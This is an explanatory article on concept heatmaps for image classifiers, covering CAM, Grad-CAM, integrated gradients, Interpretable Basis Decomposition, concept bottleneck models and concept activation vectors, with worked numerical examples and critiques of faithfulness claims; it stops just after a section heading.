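# Concept heatmaps: showing which image regions support a concept and a classifier's decision

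## What a concept heatmap shows and what it is made from

A concept heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image that marks where an image classifier detects a concept, or where that concept raises or lowers the score of a class. A concept is a property a person can name, such as "sofa" or "striped". Ordinary heatmaps, which researchers have drawn for deep networks since about 2013, mark the regions that mattered for a decision but don't show what the network recognised there.

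When a network classifies a photograph as "living room", an ordinary heatmap colours the parts of the image that raised that score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, divided such a score among named concepts and drew a map for each one. Wall accounted for 24.8% of the score, sofa for 9.3%, table for 6.25%, and smaller concepts for roughly another 19%. The remaining 40.2%, called the residual, matched no concept in their dictionary.

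The labels matter most where one region contains several things. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and their ordinary heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype, and the training images supported this, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. But they had to infer "gender" themselves from a highlighted head, which would also fit glasses or a surgical cap.

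### Feature maps, scores and concept vectors

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the previous layer's output. Each layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid with a list of numbers (the feature vector) at each location. In one network from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), the last grid had 14 by 14 locations with 1,024 numbers at each. Each number comes from a unit that responds to some visual pattern. In a version trained to recognise scenes, the units that counted most for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

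Each location has a receptive field, the set of input pixels that can influence it. In deep layers these fields are large and overlap heavily, so they usually reach well beyond the small square that represents the location on the photograph. A warm square therefore means that something in the receptive field, possibly outside the square, produced a response.

The network computes one number per class, the class score or logit, from the last feature map, and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Explanations usually target the score because a class's probability can rise even if its own score stays the same, when the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for maximising the score when generating images of a class.

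A concept vector is a direction in the space of feature vectors that stands for a concept. One common way to get one is to train a linear classifier to separate feature vectors at locations that show a sofa from those at locations that don't, and use the classifier's weights as the concept vector. The dot product of the concept vector and the feature vector at a location (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) then measures how strongly "sofa" is present there.

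### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced, applies to networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces the grid of feature vectors with their mean, and a linear layer takes the dot product of that mean with a vector of class weights. Write $a_{ij}$ for the feature vector at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of locations, $w_c$ for the weights of class $c$ and $b_c$ for a constant. The class score is

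$$S_c = w_c\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} w_c\cdot a_{ij} + b_c .$$

The method works because averaging $a_{ij}$ over locations and then multiplying by $w_c$ gives the same result as multiplying at each location and then averaging. The score is therefore the average of $w_c\cdot a_{ij}$ over locations, plus a constant, and the grid of values $M_c(i,j)=w_c\cdot a_{ij}$ shows exactly how much each location raised or lowered the score. The original paper sums instead of averaging and sets the constant to zero, which doesn't change the heatmap.

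To display the map, one enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Interpolation makes the map look smooth but adds no detail, and a coarse grid locates objects less accurately. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet, a standard network of the time, to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7. The network became slightly worse at classifying, but its error at drawing a box around the object, with five guesses allowed, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, which they attributed to the finer grid.

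If the class weights $w_c$ are a sum of concept vectors plus a residual, then $w_c\cdot a_{ij}$ splits into matching terms at every location, and the CAM becomes one map per concept plus one for the residual. Interpretable Basis Decomposition produced the living-room figures this way.

Many networks have further nonlinear layers between the last feature map and the class score, and then no fixed $w_c$ exists. Grad-CAM puts a gradient in its place. The gradient of the class score with respect to $a_{ij}$ states how fast the score would change if the numbers at that location changed slightly. Selvaraju and colleagues averaged it over all locations and used the result as weights:

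$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{ij}},\qquad L_c(i,j)=\max\big(0,\ \alpha_c\cdot a_{ij}\big).$$

On a CAM-type network, $\alpha_c$ equals $w_c$ up to a constant factor, so the two maps agree wherever the CAM is positive. On other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation that holds near the given image, and its values no longer average to the class score. The $\max$ removes every region that counts against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because maps without it also highlighted other objects and localised the class less well. Omitting it shows contributions in both directions. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents Grad-CAM in the same steps, right after gradient saliency.

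### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

CAM and Grad-CAM stop at the feature map. To reach the pixels, Simonyan and colleagues started from the case of a purely linear score, where the weight on each pixel states its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their saliency value for the pixel at row $i$, column $j$ of image $I$ is the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels $k$:

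$$M_{ij}=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right| .$$

One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether a pixel supports or opposes the class.

A worse problem appears where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a tiny example: a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and accumulates gradients along the straight line between the two:

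$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is one half and the distance is 2, so the input gets an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

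Completeness still leaves the user to choose a baseline and a path. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ gives black pixels zero attribution, so a black sofa can vanish from the map. The path matters when, for example, a function returns the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values, which average over all orders of switching inputs on, attribute half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between them somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that the theorems singling out integrated gradients each fix the kind of attribution and the path beforehand.

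In these formulas, $F$ does not have to be a class score. If $F$ is the score for the concept "sofa", the map shows which pixels produced the sofa detection. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network by its own rules, can also produce such a map.

### Where a concept is, where it counts, and what set it off

People often confuse three maps. A presence map shows where the network detects a concept. A contribution map shows where the concept raises or lowers a given class score. A pixel attribution of the concept score shows what in the photograph caused the detection.

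Suppose a small network has a grid of only four locations (upper left, upper right, lower left, lower right), and three concept vectors at right angles to each other describe its feature vectors completely. For the class "living room" the numbers could be these:

| Concept | Weight for "living room" | Concept score at the four locations | Contribution at the four locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain | 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
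| Sofa | 2 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 |
| Sink | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, −4 |

The class score is the average contribution, (8 − 4) / 4 = 1. The presence map for "curtain" highlights the whole upper half of the picture, but its contribution map is blank. The sink is as strongly present as the sofa but counts against the class, so Grad-CAM's clipping would remove it.

Neither map shows what caused the sofa score of 4. If nearly every sofa in the training photographs stood behind a coffee table, the concept vector may respond mainly to coffee tables. The table's pixels lie within the receptive field of the lower-left location, so both maps would look just as they do now. Only an attribution of the sofa score to the pixels could show that the score came from the table.

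In real networks, too, a concept can be present in an image yet have little effect on the classifier's decision. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, extracted 16 concepts from a detector of manipulated faces and drew both presence and contribution maps. Their presence map marks each location where a concept's score exceeds a learned threshold. Their contribution map measures effects on the class score relative to an artificial reference point at which every concept sits exactly on its threshold. One concept that mostly covered the background was active in 100% of the images, and another, which overlapped most with hair, in at least 99.7%. Both had a negligible effect on the output, as measured by the detector's sensitivity over the test set. A concept they named "fake-mouth" was active in 13% of the real test images and 82% of those made with one face-swapping method,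 and it pushed the output strongly towards "fake". Presence maps alone would give no reason to rank this concept above the background one.

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, express the same distinction in formulas. They split each feature vector into one part per concept, plus a part for whatever no concept covers. The length of a concept's part gives its presence map, which they call a concept activation map. The dot product of that part with the class weights gives its contribution map, or concept relevance heatmap. Unlike a length, a contribution can be negative. In networks with the final layers that CAM requires, the contributions add up to the class score, apart from the constant term.

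### Concept bottleneck models

All the methods so far explain networks that were not trained to use concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced networks that are. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its prediction as $\hat y = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores and $f$ predicts the class from those scores alone. If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an x-ray artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that score and the model will recompute the diagnosis.

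On CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues' model used 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The version that learned both steps together misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and got about 3% of the attributes wrong. The original definition lets $f$ be any function, and for knee x-rays they used a small neural network. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) defines $f$ as linear, so each concept contributes its score times its weight to the class score, with no residual.

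But these contributions don't show where in the image the evidence for a concept lies. A CBM in its basic form gives one number for "black wing" over the whole image, so a heatmap has to be made by attributing that number to pixels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) drew such maps and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A CBM can therefore give the exact contribution of "black wing" to a decision even when its evidence for that concept came from somewhere other than the wing.

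### Measuring whether a map is right

A heatmap can be right in two senses. The first is faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Selvaraju and colleagues estimated faithfulness by covering patches of an image, recording how much the class score changed, and comparing the resulting ranking of patches with the heatmap's. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was low for both Grad-CAM (0.254) and CAM (0.208), where 1 would be perfect agreement.

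Localisation accuracy measures how well the map falls on the region that people annotated. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the annotated object, and the accuracy is the share of hits. A stricter measure is the overlap between a box drawn around the warm region and the annotated box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. When Zhou, Khosla and colleagues required a ratio of at least 0.5 on CUB, CAM located the bird in 41.0% of the photographs, compared with 5.5% by chance.

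A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients marks some of the leaf. This is an error if the map is compared with a box around the butterfly, but the network may well use leaves to recognise butterflies. If it does, a map that left out the leaf would be unfaithful.

The deletion and insertion tests don't need human annotation. As *RISE* (2018) defines them, deletion removes pixels in order of importance according to the map and records the class probability after each step. If the map highlights the pixels that support the class, the probability drops fast and the area under its curve is small. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion starts from the real image and favours sharp maps, while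 insertion starts from a black image and favours maps that spread out. Deleting regions can also produce images unlike any in the training data, and this alone can lower the class probability.

The output to measure when testing a concept heatmap depends on the claim. Removing a region and measuring the change in the "sofa" score tests whether that region caused the detection of "sofa". Measuring the change in the "living room" score tests whether the region mattered for the classification. A drop in the "living room" score does not by itself show that the sofa was responsible, because removing the region also removes everything else in it.

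## Splitting a class score into named concepts and drawing a map for each

The living-room percentages came from Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2018. IBD explains a trained classifier by expressing its weights for a class as a sum of concept vectors. It requires access to the network's last feature map and a set of images in which people have outlined concepts, but it does not change the network.

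### Training a vector for each concept

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged five annotated image collections into the Broden dataset, which has labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For IBD, Zhou and colleagues kept only the objects and parts, whose outlines come from the ADE20K and Pascal collections. Dropping concepts with fewer than 10 images left 660 concepts and about 30,000 images for training and testing.

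They shrank the outlines to the size of the feature map, so each grid location carries the labels found at one point of the photograph. A location can have several labels, such as "cat" and "leg", so every concept gets its own yes-or-no classifier. The classifier for concept $m$ takes the feature vector $a$ at a location and estimates the probability that the concept appears there as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(v_m\cdot a+d_m)$, where the sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the weights $v_m$ and the constant $d_m$.

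Some concepts are far rarer than others, so Zhou and colleagues resampled the training set to one positive location for every 20 negatives. They also ran five rounds of hard negative mining, which means training the classifier on negatives it still gets wrong. For "sofa" these could be armchairs or beds, and learning to reject them makes the vector more specific.

How well this works depends on the network whose features the classifiers use. Zhou and colleagues measured mean average precision, which is 1 if every classifier ranks all positives above all negatives. For networks trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 scene classes, the score was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50.

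The last step turns the weights into a concept vector by subtracting their mean $\bar v_m$ and scaling the result to length 1:

$$q_m=\frac{v_m-\bar v_m}{\lVert v_m-\bar v_m\rVert}.$$

The length of $v_m$ depends on incidental details of training, and scaling removes that influence. But $q_m\cdot a$ doesn't give the classifier's decision, because it omits the constant $d_m$, which set the threshold between yes and no. A positive value at some location therefore doesn't mean that the classifier detects a sofa there.

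CSAILVision's *IBD*, the demonstration code for the paper, includes ready-made vectors for ResNet18 and a script for training new ones. It was written for PyTorch 0.3.1, so it will probably need updating to run today.

### Writing the class weights as a sum of concepts

In a network of the kind CAM requires, each class $c$ has fixed weights $w_c$. IBD looks for concept vectors and coefficients such that

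$$w_c=s_1q_1+\dots+s_nq_n+r,\qquad s_m>0,$$

with the residual vector $r$ as short as possible. If the concepts are fixed and the coefficients may have either sign, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. Its solution is $s=C^{+}w_c$, where the matrix $C$ has the concept vectors as its columns and $C^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse.

Zhou and colleagues allow only positive coefficients because they think a concept's presence is easier to understand as a reason than its absence. A concept that counts against the class can therefore only end up in the residual. The sink in the earlier example, which has a weight of −1 for "living room", would get no label or map of its own.

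They also want a short list, and they build it greedily. At each step the algorithm tries every concept not yet on the list, refits all the coefficients with the new concept included, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest residual:

$$\min_{m}\ \min_{s>0}\ \Big\lVert\, w_c-\sum_{l\ \text{chosen}}s_l\,q_l-s_m q_m\Big\rVert .$$

It would be simpler to list the concepts whose vectors are most similar to $w_c$, but if "sofa" is on the list, "armchair" probably is too, and it explains little that "sofa" doesn't. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) tried such lists on directions inside CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The lists were coherent but reconstructed the original directions poorly, and making them longer hardly helped.

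With IBD, a longer concept list shortens the residual but is harder for people to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), participants marked which concepts on a list appeared in a photograph. They recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 entries, and 56.8% when it had 32.

Other methods derive concept vectors from labelled examples in much the same way as IBD. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), IBD takes its vectors from the layer just before the class scores and uses them as building blocks for the class weights, whereas concept activation vectors can come from any layer and are used to measure how important a concept is.

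### From the sum to one map per concept

Putting the sum for $w_c$ into the class score and moving each dot product inside the average gives

$$S_c=\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big(\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}s_m\,q_m\cdot a_{ij}\Big)+\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}r\cdot a_{ij}+b_c .$$

The grid of values $s_m\,q_m\cdot a_{ij}$ is the contribution map of concept $m$, and its average is the concept's contribution to the score. The residual's map is $r\cdot a_{ij}$. At every location, the concept maps and the residual map sum to the CAM. A concept's share is its contribution divided by the sum of all contributions. This sum excludes the constant $b_c$, which belongs to no concept or location.

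Zhou and colleagues draw $q_m\cdot a_{ij}$ without the coefficient $s_m$. Since $s_m$ is the same at every location, this presence map has the same pattern as the contribution map, but the coefficient matters when comparing two concepts. If the software stretches each map to the full range of colours, a concept that contributes 3% looks as warm as one that contributes 25%. Drawing all the contribution maps, including the residual's, on one colour scale avoids this.

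### A worked example

Suppose the feature vectors have three entries and the weights for "living room" are (3, 2, 1). The dictionary has two concepts, wall with the vector (1, 0, 0) and sofa with (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both vectors have length 1, and we skip subtracting the mean to keep the numbers simple.

The algorithm picks sofa first because sofa alone, with a coefficient of 3.4, leaves a residual of length 1.56, while wall alone would leave 2.24. It then adds wall and refits both coefficients. Only sofa has a nonzero second entry, so 0.8 times its coefficient must equal 2, which gives 2.5. Sofa then supplies 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 of the first entry, and wall's coefficient must be 1.5 to supply the rest. Neither concept has a nonzero third entry, so the residual is (0, 0, 1).

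| Location | Feature vector | Wall | Sofa | Residual | CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | 4.5 | 10.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Share | | 22.5% | 52.5% | 25% | 100% |

Location 1 is pure wall, since its feature vector is exactly twice the wall vector. Yet sofa contributes 3 there, which is as much as wall does and three quarters of sofa's contribution at its strongest location. This happens because the two vectors overlap, with a dot product of 0.6, so whatever registers as wall also registers as sofa, 60% as strongly. A viewer would see a warm patch labelled "sofa" on a bare wall in the photograph.

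Real IBD vectors also overlap. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) reused the published vectors in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* and had to adapt their own formulas because the vectors are not at right angles to each other.

Neither concept responds at location 4, so the wall and sofa maps are blank there. Only the residual map shows this location's contribution, which is a fifth of the total.

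### How the shares depend on the dictionary

If we remove wall from the dictionary but keep the network and image the same, sofa's coefficient returns to 3.4. Sofa then contributes 14.28 of the 20, so its share rises from 52.5% to 71.4%. Of the 4.5 that wall used to contribute, 3.78 goes to sofa and only 0.72 to the residual. Most of a missing concept's contribution can therefore be credited to concepts that overlap with it, so leaving a concept out doesn't necessarily make the residual much larger.

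A concept's vector also depends on the photographs used to train it. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts on a ResNet18 scene classifier, once with ADE20K images and once with Pascal images, the two sources of IBD's training data. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. They used labels for whole images, whereas IBD uses labelled locations, so the figure may differ for IBD. They suspect that differences between the image collections caused the low similarity. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible.

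A fixed set of vectors still allows more than one exact split. IBD splits the class weights, but one can instead split the feature vectors, as multi-dimensional concept discovery does. Location 1 then gives 6 to wall and 0 to sofa, as a person would expect. At location 2, however, wall gets −4.5, because rebuilding (0, 2, 1) from the sofa vector overshoots the first entry and a negative amount of wall corrects for this. Over the whole image, wall receives 2.25, sofa 12.75 and the residual 5, which again total 20, but sofa's share is now 63.75%. The two splits agree only when the concept vectors are at right angles.

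Explaining one class at a time is also ambiguous, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Subtracting 1.5 times the wall vector from the weights of every class changes all scores on a given image by the same amount, so every probability stays the same. But the weights for "living room" become (1.5, 2, 1), wall drops out of the explanation, and sofa's share becomes 67.7%. In Zhou and colleagues' living-room photograph, wall had the largest named share. Walls may well raise the scores for "bedroom" and "office" just as much, in which case they don't explain why the network chose "living room". To explain a choice between two classes, one can decompose the difference between their weight vectors.

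Percentages become especially misleading when some terms are negative. Requiring positive coefficients doesn't prevent negative terms, because $q_m\cdot a_{ij}$ and the residual can still be negative. In the earlier example with a sofa and a sink, the sofa contributed 8 and the sink −4. IBD would put the sink in the residual and report shares of 200% for the sofa and −100% for the residual. If the sink contributed −7 instead, the total would be 1 and the sofa's share would be 800%, even though its contribution was still 8. Reporting the contributions themselves, next to their total, is safer.

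### Networks whose weights change with the image

For networks without fixed class weights, Zhou and colleagues decompose the averaged gradient $\alpha_c$ from Grad-CAM:

$$\alpha_c(x)=\sum_{m}s_m(x)\,q_m+r(x).$$

The gradient depends on the image $x$, so the algorithm has to choose the concepts and coefficients again for each image. The decomposition can include "sofa" for one living room but not for the next, so it doesn't describe how the network treats the class in general.

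The maps for one image now add up to the unclipped Grad-CAM map, so the percentages are shares of that heatmap, not of the class score. If each concept's map were clipped at zero, the maps would no longer add up to the Grad-CAM map, because negative values in one concept's map can cancel positive values in another's.

To compare how whole classes break down into concepts in different networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with average pooling and retrained the networks. This gave each class fixed weights, but the results describe the altered networks, not the originals.

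### Published decompositions

For a photograph that the network classified as "topiary garden", a garden of clipped bushes, the concept hedge contributed 20.99% of the score. The next largest contributions came from palm (7.57%), tail (6.60%), brush (5.72%), sculpture (5.17%), sheep (4.53%) and flower (3.44%). The residual was 45.97%, more than twice the share of any concept.

"Tail" and "sheep" could make sense because gardeners often clip topiary into the shapes of animals, and the network may have learned to recognise those shapes. Or the "sheep" vector may respond largely to grass, since sheep usually stand on it in photographs. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart would require testing the vector on images of grass without sheep and of sheep without grass.

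The same problem arises with two correct predictions by VGG16, where "airplane" contributed to the prediction of "crosswalk" and "sofa" to the prediction of "market". Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that VGG16 may be right for the wrong reasons, and noted that ResNet18 relied on more relevant concepts for the same images. They may be correct, but VGG16's concept classifiers were also less accurate, so its "airplane" vector may be a poor detector of airplanes. For instance, it might respond to long painted lines on asphalt, which runways and crosswalks share, in which case the network would be using relevant evidence that was mislabeled as "airplane".

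The method looks more useful where two networks disagree. One photograph, whose correct label was "recreation room", showed a table covered with playing cards. ResNet18 classified it as an art school, with hand, paper and drawing as the main concepts. VGG16 classified it as a cafeteria, with table, chair and map. These concepts offer a possible explanation for each mistake, which someone could test by replacing the cards with a plain tablecloth.

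One can also compare the coefficients for a whole class across networks, without any image. For "shoe shop", "shoe" was a key concept in all four networks. The key concepts also included "boot" and "price tag" in VGG16, and "glass" and "check-in desk" in AlexNet.

### The size of the residual

Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% for a ResNet50 trained on scenes, using their 660 concepts. They conclude that the concepts in the explanation do not account for most of the network's behaviour. If this figure is a share of the score, the concepts cover the topiary garden and the living room better than the average case.

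The paper doesn't specify whether the 65.9% residual is a share of the score or of the length of the class-weight vector, and the two can differ a good deal. In the worked example with sofa alone, the residual is 29% of the score and 42% of the vector's length, but only 17% of its squared length, the usual measure of how much a least-squares fit leaves unexplained. If Zhou and colleagues meant length, the concepts would account for about 57% of the squared length.

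Adding concepts might not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network may rely on visual features that correspond to no human concept, in which case even a very large dictionary would leave a residual.

But a small residual wouldn't prove that the names are right. ResNet18's feature vectors have only 512 entries. If coefficients could be positive or negative and the list could be any length, 660 unrelated vectors could rebuild almost any class weights, whatever their names. A good fit is informative only because the coefficients are positive and the list is short.

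### Network Dissection as a baseline

Zhou and colleagues compared IBD with ordinary heatmaps and with an explanation built from Network Dissection, which attaches names to single units. For each unit $u$, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in Broden. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image, mark the region $M_u$ above the threshold, and compare it with the outline $L_m$ of each concept across the dataset:

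$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,m}=\frac{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cap L_m(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cup L_m(x)|}.$$

This is the overlap ratio from the CUB box test, applied to regions of any shape. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since a region can meet it while barely overlapping the outline. At the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people as descriptions of what the unit responded to. These figures cover only the units that raters had found interpretable.

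To explain a decision, one multiplies each unit's average output by its class weight, ranks the units by the result, and shows the maps of the top few with their names. This is equivalent to IBD with a fixed set of vectors, each with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. The products for all units plus the constant add up exactly to the class score, so no residual is needed. But many units match their named concept only weakly or have no name.

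Single units are worth examining because they match nameable concepts more often than random directions do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that AlexNet layer, which preserves all the information in it, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. However, a unit's name depends on the images used to label it. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units of a scene classifier with ADE20K and again with Pascal, and at least 60 received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

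### What the crowd workers judged

Zhou and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies used AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50, all trained on Places365. Each worker saw the same prediction attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", each with a different explanation. The worker rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable and could add a comment. An explanation had at most four heatmaps, each reduced to a mask of its warmest 20% of pixels. The maps from IBD and Network Dissection came with concept names.

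The first study compared explanation methods on the same network and decision. Each comparison used 200 ratings from at least 40 workers. On average, the workers found IBD's explanations more reasonable than those from CAM, Grad-CAM and Network Dissection, for every network tested. One worker preferred IBD to Network Dissection because it "explains more items that are usually in a locker room". Another preferred CAM's single map, finding it simpler and slightly more accurate.

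The worker who made the locker-room comment judged whether the items belong in a locker room, which anyone can do without knowing what the network computed. If a network relied on a watermark in the corner, a faithful map of it would probably have struck the workers as unreasonable. The ratings therefore support the claim in Zhou and colleagues' abstract that their explanations are more interpretable, but not the claim that they are more faithful. The comparison with CAM also changes two things at once, since IBD adds names and shows more maps.

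In the second study, both robots used the same explanation method but different networks. One always used ResNet50, and the other used AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or a mirrored ResNet50 with all its filters flipped horizontally. The workers saw only images on which the two networks agreed. With IBD explanations, they rated ResNet50 as more reasonable than the three weaker networks and mostly saw no difference between ResNet50 and its mirrored version. IBD did better than CAM in this task, but it only matched or marginally beat Grad-CAM.

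This design is stronger, because it has a right answer that the workers didn't know, and the mirrored network tests whether they see differences where there are none. However, the better networks also have more accurate concept classifiers. The weaker networks may have seemed less reasonable partly because their concept vectors produced worse labels. If so, the workers could pick out the better network without learning anything about how either one reached its decision. Giving both networks equally accurate concept vectors would help to separate the effect of network quality from the effect of label quality.

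### What an exact sum establishes

Zhou and colleagues call an IBD explanation "faithful to the network" because its terms, together with the residual, add up to the class score. For a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the sum is exact, but it would be exact for any set of vectors, because the residual is defined as the class score minus the other terms. If a programming error replaced the sofa vector with random numbers, the terms in the worked example would still sum to 20.

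In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) set a stricter standard. They call an explanation faithful if its concepts are enough to reproduce the model's outputs for all classes, using a calculation simple enough for a reader to follow. They also require a measure of faithfulness to fall when random concepts replace the real ones. In the worked example, named concepts supply 15 of the total score of 20 for "living room". If "dining room" scored 17, all from named concepts, adding up only the named terms would predict "dining room", although the network chose "living room". Kumar and Ahuja tested methods that discover concepts without labels, so they give no figure for IBD. Its mean residual gives little reason to expect that the named terms alone would reproduce the predictions well.

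More than one set of vectors can closely match a classifier's predictions. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compared two versions of a decomposition, one whose coefficients came from language descriptions and one that learned them from the data. The two were equally accurate, but on a test that deletes concepts and checks how the prediction changes, the first scored 0.902 and the second 0.507 (higher is better).

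Ramaswamy and colleagues examined the five named concepts with the largest IBD coefficients for each of ten randomly chosen scene classes. "Bicycle" and "sewing machine" were among the five for "physics lab", and "shanties" and "patty" for "indoor store". They also measured how well a linear classifier could learn each concept, adjusting for how common it was. All ten classes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five concepts were harder to learn than the class: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

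Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a network can hardly recognise a bathroom by means of concepts that are harder to learn than bathrooms.

However, a network can classify images reliably using several concepts that it detects unreliably. It might miss the toilet in one photograph and the bathtub in another, and still recognise both rooms as bathrooms. Low learnability is therefore a reason to check a concept's vector before trusting its label, but the network may still use the concept.

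The exact sum also applies only at the feature map, so a warm square doesn't show which pixels produced it. Chormai and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the contribution of each IBD component back to patches of the image, for seven scene classes in ResNet18. They then removed the most relevant patches of all the components, filled the gaps from the surroundings, and recorded how fast the class score fell. On their measure, where lower is better, a single undivided heatmap scored 3.60, a random split into four components 3.23, and IBD 2.57. Their own method, which searches for directions that matter to the class score, scored 2.16.

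The largest error bar was 0.40, so IBD's lead over the random split is fairly clear, but its gap to the best method is about as large as the uncertainty. IBD's vectors seem to pick out separate regions that matter to the decision. However, the test doesn't use the concept names, so swapping the labels "sofa" and "wall" would leave every score the same.

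## Choosing the concept vectors

Outlining concepts pixel by pixel, as the training data for IBD requires, is the most laborious way to get concept vectors. Other methods need only a few dozen example photographs or a list of words, and some search the network's features for recurring patterns without any labels. The choice of method affects which maps one can draw and which mistakes they are likely to contain.

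### Vectors from example images

Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in 2018. To get one for "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both groups through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups' feature maps. The classifier's weights are the CAV. Their method, TCAV, then counts how often a small step in the direction of the CAV would raise the class score for images of a class such as "zebra".

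TCAV describes a class as a whole, so it produces no heatmap. It also doesn't measure how large each concept's effect is. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) points out that "grass" and "dimples" could get the same score for "golf ball" even if one contributed far more.

Position is another problem, because a CAV trained on whole feature maps has separate weights for each location. If the stripes in the example photographs are mostly in the centre, the CAV can give stripes in the centre more weight than stripes at the edge. De Santis and colleagues therefore average the weights over all locations, which leaves one weight per unit. This vector has the same length as the feature vector at a single location, so one can apply it anywhere in the image.

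They also replace the classifier with a simpler calculation:

$$p=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{random}},$$

where each $\bar a$ is the mean feature vector over all images and locations in a group. Earlier work had found that such differences between group means, or centroids, give more consistent vectors than trained classifiers do.

### Why a good detector can be a poor concept vector

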